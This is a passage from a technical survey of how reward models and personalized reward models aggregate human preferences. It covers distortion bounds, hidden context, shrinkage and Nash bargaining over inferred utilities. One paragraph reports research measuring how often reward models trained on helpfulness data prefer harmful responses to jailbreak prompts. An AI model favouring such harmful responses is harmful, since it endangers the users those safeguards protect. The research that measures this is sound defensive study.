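The short answer wins 57.4% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to these choices scores it 0.30 higher than the detailed one. Dividing by beta gives an apparent utility advantage of 0.06, but the short answer's true average advantage is −0.09. The fitted score difference would be the same if everyone preferred the short answer by 0.06.

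The error arises because the logistic function is curved. For the majority, an advantage of 0.3 moves the choice probability 32 points away from 50%, or 106 points per unit of utility. For the minority, an advantage of 1 moves it 49 points. Each unit of a mild preference therefore counts more than twice as much as each unit of a strong one. If the link function were linear, with probability 0.5 + 0.5*d*, the short answer would win 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 0% = 45.5% of comparisons, and the pooled share would correctly favor the detailed answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that, unless the link is linear, populations with different average utilities can produce the same pooled percentages, even for a single pair.

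More consistent annotators make the error worse. With a beta of 1, everyone's choices are noisier and the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range. The short answer then wins only 48% of comparisons, which gives the right order. With perfectly consistent annotators, it wins 70%, and the data contain no information about how much the minority cares.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace several annotators' judgments of a pair with the majority's choice before training. An option preferred by 57% of annotators then gets the same label as one preferred by all of them.

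### The Borda count

A Bradley–Terry model that gives each response its own score ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals the one in the data. If the prediction were too low, raising that response's score would improve the fit. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so they also have higher Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and observed win rates to work on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

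*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines preference learning when *hidden context*, such as the annotator's identity, affects judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

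If each person chooses consistently, a response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across people. If someone ranks dangerous medical advice last of 100 responses and a dull answer second to last, the two are one percentile apart, however harmful the advice is. Strength of preference affects the Borda count only through the number of responses ranked between the two being compared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses in order of average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. In general, the two orders can differ, even when, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

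In a simulation, each option had a number from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. The others had a utility of either twice their number or zero, with equal probability, so their average utility was still equal to their number. Options above 0.8 therefore had the highest average utility, but they lost to everything below 0.8 half the time. This gave them a Borda count of about 0.5, the same as an option at 0.4. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

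Hidden context also occurs in real data. In Anthropic's public dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response to a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both.

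They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. When they ranked responses by the low end of this distribution, the jailbreak rate fell to 20% in one version and 13% in another, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. This method can reveal disagreement without a record of its cause, but the estimated spread, like utility differences, depends on assumptions about noise.

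### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much such errors can reduce average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same beta. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted language model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

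If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(beta/2) × (1 + *e*^(−beta)) / (1 − *e*^(−beta))

The largest factor by which a unit of weak preference can outweigh a unit of strong preference is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1. This ratio is 2.53 when beta is 5, and about half of beta when beta is large.

An example with a beta of 5 shows why the loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50:50. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't show which response it is. If there are many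 responses, any method will probably miss it.

The table summarizes the bounds for RLHF and for *Nash learning from human feedback*, which extends the maximal lottery to training language models. The goal of Nash learning is a model whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted model. The last column applies when the trained model must stay close to the starting model, as it usually does in practice.

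| Method | Distortion without a limit on change | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | About beta/2 | About beta/2 |
| Nash learning | About beta/2 | About beta/2 |
| RLHF | At least about beta, at most proportional to beta² | Can grow exponentially with beta |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. A simplified version of Gölz and colleagues' example, again with a beta of 5, shows how the limit makes the distortion worse.

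| Response | Utility for 95% of people | Utility for 5% | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 50 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how often they beat C, so the reward model ranks B above A, although A wins 69% of their direct comparisons. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit keeps it that way, training replaces A with B, and average utility is about a quarter of what A would provide. The ranking would do no harm if training could make the language model produce C, which has the highest score.

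Larger losses require more extreme conditions. With a beta of 10 and A worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 could cause a 500-fold loss, but C would have to appear over 20,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the comparisons contain the same mix of responses that the starting model produces. If one response in a pair can be selected based on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any given beta.

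Distortion also requires a common unit and a meaningful zero, which cardinal utility alone doesn't provide. Giving everyone the same beta and range of utilities assumes the common unit, and dividing one average utility by another assumes the zero. In the example with the special response, adding 1 to all utilities would leave every choice unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.53 to 1.01. The bounds show that pooled choices can fail to identify the best response, but the size of the loss, measured as a ratio, depends on where we place the zero.

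Two later papers look for better guarantees. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method that converges to the direction of the population's average utility, under additional assumptions about how preferences vary. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the optimal bound can hold for several overlapping groups at once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the population's distribution of preferences, whereas one is not.

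### Asking for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices can be insufficient even when people agree on which responses are better. Suppose one language model gives the better answer to a medical question and another writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only these labels must select the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. The theorem assumes that each label records only which response is better. Percentages from repeated judgments would contain more information, but turning them into differences in strength of preference requires the usual assumptions about noise.

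Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by having five labelers state how much they would pay for the better response in over 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. They then adapted DPO to fit these amounts. On new data, the squared error between predicted and stated amounts was 56% lower than with ordinary DPO, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

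That test used the same kind of label as the training, so it favored the method trained on amounts. The result shows that a model can partly predict the amounts from the text, so they aren't pure noise, but it doesn't show that they measure utility. Squared error also penalizes a model whose differences have the right proportions but the wrong unit.

A smaller experiment provides more direct evidence. Labelers judged responses to three prompts separately, then said which of two models they preferred overall, given that the models differed only on those prompts. The method trained on amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The amounts therefore helped predict a different kind of judgment, which requires weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

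In full-scale training, models trained with the stated amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for models trained without them. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts gave better results when the responses differed in substance and worse results when they differed in style.

The labelers stated amounts but never paid them, and in a separate check they agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem allows one constant for the whole reward function, not a different one for each labeler. This scaling assumes that everyone's preferences are equally spread out, so a labeler who cared three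 times as much about every improvement would have no more influence than the others.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes only that the noise in each comparison is logistic. It doesn't specify how utility differences vary from one pair to another. The researchers' other argument, that the amounts contradict the model because their distribution isn't logistic, therefore doesn't hold.

### When order is enough

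Picking the best response from a list requires only the right order, so Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method than the Bradley–Terry model. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. With unlimited data and random opponents, this score would be the log-odds of the Borda count, so it would rank responses in the same order as the Bradley–Terry model.

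This argument applies better to selection from a list than to RLHF, where the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the sizes of score differences matter. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and the penalty strength is 1. The trained model gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if the score difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, although the ranking is the same in both cases.

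Differences also matter because all prompts share one network, and training can improve some responses at the expense of others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a DPO run, the average error fell, but 27% ended with a larger error than they started with. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much each response matters. When annotators disagree, as in the example of short and detailed answers, even the recovered order of average utilities may be wrong.

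### Richer representations

More detailed reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, its *representation*, then calculates a score from it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the representation treats different responses as the same. *Agreement cost* arises when no single set of scores fits people's pooled preferences between the responses the representation does distinguish.

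Their example has three responses in a cycle, each of which beats the next two-thirds of the time. If the representation can't distinguish the first from the third, the model has to predict a 50% split between them, although the third wins two-thirds of the time. A representation that distinguishes all three avoids this problem, but scores still can't fit the cycle, because the log-odds around it add up to 2.08 and score differences around any cycle add up to zero. The model fits best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. The total error is the same as before, but all of it is now agreement cost.

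Dong and colleagues tested increasingly detailed representations on simulated preferences and on real preferences about jokes and sushi. As detail increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they present as a trade-off. However, if a richer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a model using it can assign the same scores as the coarser model. With unrestricted scores and perfect fitting, adding detail therefore can't increase the total error, so cycles alone don't explain why it sometimes rose.

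A reward model can also make errors because it represents responses too coarsely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A. The same weights have to fit all comparisons, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may reverse the annotators' unanimous preference. Giving each response its own score would prevent this reversal, but the model would still rank responses by Borda count rather than by average utility.

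## Personalized reward models as individual utility functions

Some people prefer short answers and others prefer detailed ones. A single reward model can't represent this difference, but a *personalized reward model* can give the same response a different score for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49% of people, and one that picks at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that could correctly predict each person's preference could give everyone the response they prefer.

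If these scores were cardinal utilities, they could serve as each person's inputs to bargaining solutions and welfare sums. But a new user may make only ten comparisons, far too few to train a separate network. Designers therefore train most of the model on other people's choices and estimate only a few parameters for each person.

### How the models represent a person

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each person by a *latent variable*, a list of numbers *z* that nobody observes directly. Their method, VPL, works as follows:

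1. An encoder network takes several of a person's past comparisons as input and outputs a probability distribution for *z*.
2. The program draws a value of *z* from that distribution.
3. A reward network takes a response and *z* as input and outputs a score.
4. The Bradley–Terry model turns differences between scores into predictions of the same person's other choices.

The training loss for each choice is

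−log P(choice | *z*) + KL(*q*, *p*)

The first term penalizes poor predictions. In the second, *q* is the encoder's distribution for this person, *p* is a fixed prior distribution shared by everyone, and KL measures how far *q* is from *p*. The trained encoder estimates *z* for a new person from a few comparisons, without retraining.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a weighted sum instead. In their method, PReF, the reward of response *y* for person *i* is

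*rᵢ*(*y*) = *λᵢ*₁*φ*₁(*y*) + *λᵢ*₂*φ*₂(*y*) + …

A shared network calculates the features *φ* from the text, and each person has their own weights *λ*. Suppose Carla's weights are 2 for brevity and 0.5 for formality. A response that scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality gets a reward of 2, and one that scores 0 for brevity and 2 for formality gets a reward of 1, so she should pick the first response 73% of the time. Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression estimates the weights.

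Barreto and colleagues also learn shared features and personal weights, and *LoRe* (2025) breaks rewards down similarly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each person's comparisons into two sets. The model infers the person's preferences from one set and calculates personalized rewards for the other.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each person's preferences with an *ideal point*, an old idea from psychology. A network maps each response to a point in a space, and people prefer responses closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared *prototypes*, so representing a new person takes only a few weights. In one version, the difference between the two responses' squared distances from the ideal point determines the choice.

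### Results with simulated and real people

The table compares how accurately a single reward model and a personalized one predicted choices.

| Method | Whose preferences | Single model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Two simulated users, one valuing helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL | Four simulated users, each valuing a different quality | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL | Real choices between images, with added simulated color preferences | 75.4% | 95.2% |
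| PAL | Real people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 59.3% | 59.7% |

All the large gains come from simulated disagreement. For the first two rows, Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, so a single model had little chance of doing better than guessing. VPL inferred each user's preferences from two to eight comparisons and still beat the single model when a quarter of those answers were wrong.

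With real people, PAL gained less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the data. The researchers who collected the Reddit comparisons gave workers strict criteria and kept only workers who mostly agreed with the researchers. A larger personalized model by other researchers reached 61.7% on the same data. These results don't show how much the preferences of ordinary users differ.

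Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise or formal answers. After five comparisons from a new user, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78%. After 20, PReF reached 85% and VPL 80%, while PAL rose only from 56% to 61%. The paper's text describes these scores as a measure of predicted preferences, but the caption calls them win rates. PReF also selects the questions whose answers it can least predict. With 15 of these, it did as well as with over 40 random ones.

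Twenty-eight volunteers then made 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred responses personalized by PReF to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is better evidence than a simulation, but nobody compared the responses with ones personalized for somebody else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people like.

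### The scale of a person's rewards

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and a person's noise scale is constant, then with enough comparisons the raw scores from VPL or PReF would be cardinal utilities for that person. They would still be measured in units of that person's noise scale. For example, if Carla's true weights are *w* and her noise scale is *b*, PReF can learn only the ratio *λ* = *w*/*b*.

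Shenfeld and colleagues' penalty on large weights addresses a different ambiguity. Halving a feature's scores for all responses and doubling everyone's weight on it changes no prediction. The penalty selects one of these equivalent versions, which stabilizes training but doesn't measure anyone's noise. The ambiguity also makes the overall size of a person's weights a poor measure of how much they care. If Carla's weights for brevity and formality are 2 and 0, and Dan's are 0 and 2, halving the brevity scores and doubling the brevity weights makes hers 4 and 0 and leaves his unchanged. Her weights are then twice as large as his, although the predicted choices are the same for both.

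Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales varied widely between users, which made it harder to train one system to serve them all. Their example is that rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as rewards of 50 and 0, but these pairs differ only in their zero point, since the gap is 50 in both. Scales can differ when some users answer more consistently than others.

Their solution is to replace each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that response to the others. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 5. Their average probabilities of being preferred are 0.14, 0.37 and 0.99. If the best response's reward were 50 instead of 5, the probabilities would be 0.13, 0.37 and 1.00. The gap between the best two responses would grow from 4 to 49 in the original rewards, but only from 0.61 to 0.63 in the probabilities. This rescaling improved performance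 in a simulated maze, but it removes most of the information about strong preferences.

PAL's ideal points restrict the scale in another way. With squared distances and the same link function for everyone, the model can't represent a person who has Carla's ideal point but cares twice as much about every difference. Chen and colleagues allow each person a different link function in principle, but their training method doesn't estimate these functions.

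For the Reddit summaries, they also trained PAL with a *hinge loss*, which penalizes a comparison only until the preferred response's reward is higher by a fixed margin, usually 1. With that margin, if a pair's reward difference can vary freely, the best fit is a difference of exactly 1 whether the person prefers the first response 60% or 99% of the time. The model can predict choices well, but the sizes of its reward differences depend on the margin and on how the network generalizes, not on how consistently people choose.

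### Shrinkage toward the average

When a person has made few comparisons, a personalized model relies mainly on what it has learned from other people. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Suppose people on average prefer short answers to detailed ones by 1 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Jack, unusually, prefers detailed answers by about 2. The table shows the most probable value of his preference after different numbers of comparisons, if the model uses the population distribution as a normal prior.

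| Jack's choices | Estimated advantage of the short answer |
|---|---|
| None yet | +1.0 |
| Detailed answer 2 times out of 2 | 0.0 |
| Detailed answer 7 times out of 8 | −0.7 |
| Detailed answer 14 times out of 16 | −1.1 |
| Detailed answer 70 times out of 80 | −1.7 |
| Detailed answer 700 times out of 800 | −1.9 |

After Jack chooses the detailed answer twice, he appears exactly indifferent. After eight comparisons, the model estimates the direction of his preference correctly but only about a third of its strength.

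Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate on average, because two answers could easily be a coincidence. But it causes errors when someone compares the estimates between people. If Kate and Jack have the same preference, but she has made 800 comparisons and he has made eight, hers will look nearly three times as strong. These errors roughly cancel in a sum over many people if the prior is right and the number of comparisons each person makes is unrelated to their tastes, but not if people with unusual tastes use the system less.

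The models pull users' estimates toward different points. PReF's penalty pulls weights toward zero, so new users look indifferent rather than average. In VPL, the KL term pulls *z* toward the shared prior. PAL can start a new person at the average of earlier users. It can't place anyone's ideal point outside the region between the prototypes, however many comparisons that person makes.

More data won't necessarily solve the problem if preferences change. Sun, Xu and Wei point out that a person's judgments may shift with experience, context and goals. A model fitted to both old and new comparisons may then estimate a weak preference when the person has changed their mind.

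### How many comparisons reveal a person's type

Most of these methods need data that identify which comparisons came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without this information, comparisons can't always be used to rank responses by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends this result to any continuous link function. It also proves that standard estimation methods can't learn from data without this information how much differences in utility vary between types of people.

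In the earlier example, 70% of people chose the short answer 81.8% of the time and the other 30% chose it 0.7% of the time. With only one choice per person, we can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone chose the short answer 57.4% of the time. But if each person chose twice, 47% of people in the mixed population would choose the short answer both times, compared with 33% in the uniform one.

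Shirali and colleagues use this fact to estimate how much people differ. They don't need anyone to answer the same question twice. From pairs of different comparisons by the same person, they train a model to predict joint answers, then use it to predict how often a person would repeat a choice. Their estimate of the variance in utility differences is

[P(same choice twice) − P(choice once)²] / (slope of the logistic curve at the average difference)²

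This works well when the differences are small enough that the curve is nearly straight. In the example, it gives a variance of 2.4 squared log-odds units, but the true variance is 8.9, because the minority's strong preference lies where the curve is almost flat.

With more information, the average preference can be learned. Suppose two types of people are equally common. One prefers the short answer by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and the other prefers the detailed one by 5. If one person of each type judges the pair, both choose the short answer 0.55% of the time and both choose the detailed one 18.1% of the time. The log-odds that a unanimous choice is for the short answer are −3.5, which is the sum of 1.5 and −5, or twice the average. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training method, but the method discards every case of disagreement, which is 81% of the data here. They prove that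 with more than three types, any training loss of this general form must also discard disagreements to learn the average correctly.

In a test with three simulated types, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%. The method requires an answer from every type for every pair, and the average still measures each type's utility in units of that type's noise.

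The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives conditions under which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types. It also cites a proof that, again under structural assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify nearly everything about the distribution. Identifying a particular person's type usually takes more answers.

Suppose an analyst knows that there are two equally common types of people, one preferring short answers and the other long ones, and that each type chooses its favorite 73% of the time. The analyst can be 95% confident of a person's type once that person has chosen one kind of answer three more times than the other, which takes about six questions on average. Now suppose both types prefer short answers, but one chooses them 73% of the time and the other 88%, so the second type's preference is twice as strong. Reaching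 the same confidence then takes about 40 questions. The five to 20 comparisons in PReF's experiments may therefore be enough to learn what a person likes, but not how strongly.

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error in the wider population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different annotator. If errors vary as much between people as within one person's answers, 1,000 people making one comparison each give a bound less than half as large as 100 people making ten each. But developers who want to infer individual preferences still need several comparisons from at least some people.

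### Sets of reward functions that match disagreement

Another approach represents a population's preferences without identifying individuals. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 57% of people prefer the short answer, functions with a total weight of 0.57 should score it higher.

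The method takes as input the share of votes for each pair, with no record of who voted. It trains one reward function, calculates the remaining errors in the predicted shares, trains another function to reduce them, and then adjusts all the weights. The loss is the average squared error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends only on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population.

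They tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets. Human annotators labeled three of the datasets, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 judgments per pair, and models labeled the fourth. Sets of two to four functions often matched the vote shares better than any single function that predicts a unanimous vote for every pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because when the vote splits 57% to 43%, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.18, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 57% directly. The advantage of a set over Bradley–Terry is that each function represents a coherent point of view, which developers can use to train a separate language model.

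These functions are only ordinal utilities as far as calibration is concerned, because it depends solely on which response each function scores higher.

The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups either. Suppose half of people prefer formal answers to casual ones, and half prefer short answers to long ones. One set could contain a function that favors formal, short answers and another that favors casual, long ones. A second set could contain a function that favors formal, long answers and another that favors casual, short ones. Both sets would match the vote shares on these two questions. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to match the shares, not to recover the annotators' true preferences.

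### Testing individual strengths of preference

A researcher could test whether a personalized model has learned strength of preference by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to responses. Suppose the model gives three possible responses to Carla's request scores of 3, 2 and 0. If these are cardinal utilities, she should be indifferent between an assistant that always gives the middle response and one that gives the best response two-thirds of the time and the worst one otherwise. Scores of 9, 4 and 0 predict the same favorite in every pair, but with them she should be indifferent when the second assistant gives the best response 44% of the time.

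A researcher could also test the model against stated trade-offs, by asking Carla how many slightly better emails would make up for one much worse answer to a medical question and comparing her reply with the ratio of the model's score differences. Either test should use questions that the model was not trained on.

The main experiments with VPL, PAL, PReF and pairwise calibration measured predicted choices, success at simulated tasks, win rates or vote shares, and none used gambles or stated trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum came closer by asking labelers to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others, but they didn't design the experiment to test personalized models.

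Researchers could run a partial test on existing data. The dataset behind VPL's simulated users contains numerical ratings of each response for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and Poddar and colleagues used these ratings to decide which response each user would choose. For each user, researchers could compare the learned reward differences with the differences in ratings, for instance with Kaufmann and colleagues' distance correlation. However, if simulated users always choose the higher-rated response, their choices don't depend on how far apart the ratings are. Testing the claim that choice probabilities reveal strength of preference would require simulated users who choose the lower-rated response more often when the ratings are close.

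## Using inferred utilities in bargaining and in welfare sums

When researchers infer utilities for everyone a decision affects, those utilities will contain errors. Whether an error matters depends on how the researchers combine people's utilities.

### Which errors change the decision

Leo and Mia want to share an apartment and must choose between two, X and Y. If they can't agree, each stays in their current home. This is the *disagreement outcome*, with a utility of 0 for both. X is worth 5 to Leo and 1 to Mia, while Y is worth 2 to Leo and 3 to Mia. A utilitarian chooses the option with the highest sum of their utilities. Nash's bargaining solution is the option with the highest product of their gains over the disagreement outcome.

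| | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Product for X | Product for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Mia's utilities doubled | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Leo's utilities squared | 26 | 7 | 25 | 12 |

With the true utilities, X has the higher sum and Y the higher product. An analyst who assumes that Mia is as noisy as Leo, when she is really half as noisy, will double her utilities. This reverses the order of the sums but not of the products, because both products double. Nash's solution is therefore unaffected by unknown differences in noise between people, though nonlinear errors in one person's scale, such as squaring Leo's utilities, can change it.

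*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a similar example, in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. If the EU's payoff is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the EU's payoff doesn't change the tariff. But if the country's payoff is √*t*, which makes it more averse to risk, the tariff falls to 1/3.

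A wrong link function also distorts the relative sizes of one person's gains. Suppose Leo picks X over his current home 99.9% of the time and Y over it 73% of the time, while Mia picks X over hers 62% of the time and Y 95%. The product of their gains is higher for X with a logistic link (3.4 against 2.9) but higher for Y with a normal link (1.01 against 0.94). Unanimous answers and decoys can cause the same kind of distortion, and all these errors can change the welfare sum as well.

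Nash's solution also depends on each person's zero, which doesn't affect the order of the sums. If Mia's current home were two units worse for her than the analyst thinks, her gains would be 3 and 5, and X would have the higher product (15 against 10). The analyst therefore has to ask people to compare the disagreement outcome with the possible agreements. If almost any agreement is better than none, their answers will be nearly unanimous and won't show how much better the agreements are.

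These comparisons may also be noisier than others, because having no deal is so different from having one. Suppose Leo is twice as noisy when he compares Y with his current home as when he compares the two apartments. The analyst infers a gain of 1 from Y instead of 2, adds the correct difference of 3 between the apartments, and gets a gain of 4 from X. X then has the higher product, 4 against 3 for Y. Nash's solution can therefore change when noise varies across one person's comparisons, even though it is unaffected when noise varies only between people.

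### Nash welfare over learned rewards

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply Nash's product to reward models to train one language model for several parties. Each party is a person or group whose comparisons the developer can identify. In their example, half of the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair splits 50:50, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward model for each half, B has the highest product, 1/4, while A and C each have a product of 0.

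Their method has two steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward function for each party. Each function is a weighted sum of features of the text. The parties' weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, so one party's comparisons help to estimate the rewards of the others.
2. For each candidate language model, find the lowest product of the parties' average rewards that is still plausible given the data. Choose the candidate for which this product is highest.

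Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen model approaches the best achievable product (strictly, its geometric mean) as comparisons accumulate. With *n* comparisons per party, *M* parties, *d* features and *r* shared patterns, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√[(*r*² + *dr*² log *d* / *M* + log(*M*/*δ*)) / *n*]

where *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound is looser if the data say little about the responses that the best model would give. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than √(*r*/*n*). The chosen model is approximately efficient, in that no alternative could raise one party's average reward by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. In a simulation with 24 parties in three groups, pooled reward models stayed well short of the best product even with more data.

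The same bound holds if developers maximize the sum of rewards or the lowest reward, so the proofs give no reason to prefer one of these formulas over another. They also assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that each person's zero point is known.

The method has no disagreement outcome. Zhong and colleagues make all rewards positive by adding the same large constant to everyone's. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different choices, but comparisons can't show which constant is right. Suppose the learned rewards equal Leo's and Mia's utilities before a constant *c* is added. With *c* added, the product is *c*² + 6*c* + 5 for X and *c*² + 5*c* + 6 for Y, so X wins whenever *c* is above 1.

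The constant also makes the result depend on how noisy each party's choices are. If the constant is 10, the products are 165 for X and 156 for Y, so X has the higher product. If Mia were half as noisy, her learned rewards would double but the constant would not, and the products would be 180 for X and 192 for Y, so Y would have the higher product. Developers could remove this dependence by measuring each party's gain over a real disagreement outcome, such as keeping the current language model.

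### Two kinds of cardinal utility

Even precise estimates may be on the wrong scale for bargaining. Nash's theory uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which describe choices between gambles. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) reexamined the theory's foundations. Its version describes each player by preferences over lotteries on the possible agreements and the disagreement outcome, as Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*.

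In these terms, Y wins because Mia would take a bigger risk to get it than Leo would take to get X, and we can calculate each person's limit without comparing Leo's units with Mia's. Mia would accept up to a 67% risk of no deal to try for Y instead of settling for X, because a one-third chance of 3 is worth 1. Leo would accept up to a 60% risk to try for X instead of settling for Y, because a 40% chance of 5 is worth 2.

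Choice consistency measures how easily people tell options apart, which may not match the risks they would take. Suppose Leo's consistency gives utilities of 5 for X and 2 for the alternative, but he would accept up to an 84% risk of no deal for a chance of X rather than take the alternative for certain. The utilities that describe his choices under risk are then in the ratio 25 to 4, the square of the original ratio, and X has the higher product of the parties' utilities.

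The usual model makes the two scales coincide by assumption, because it gives each gamble its expected utility plus random noise. Loomes and Sugden's data rejected this combination, and it can also give misleading estimates of people's attitudes to risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. The utility of an amount *m* is *m*^(1−*ω*)/(1−*ω*), and a higher *ω* means more aversion to risk. Anyone with an *ω* above 0.19 prefers the $5. But if the logistic noise is the same for everyone, the model implies that someone with an *ω* of 0.75 takes the gamble 22% of the time and someone with an *ω* of 5 takes it 44% of the time. At high values of *ω*, the utility difference shrinks while the noise stays the same, so the predicted choices become more random.

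This makes it hard to identify very cautious people with the model. Apesteguia and Ballester compared it with a *random parameter model*, in which the noise affects *ω* itself, so that greater aversion to risk always makes a person less likely to choose the gamble. Using choices by 253 Danish adults, they estimated an average *ω* of 0.66 with the usual model and 0.75 with the alternative. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Suppose someone bargains over $100 with a risk-neutral opponent, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives that person $25 if *ω* is 0.66 and $20 if it is 0.75.

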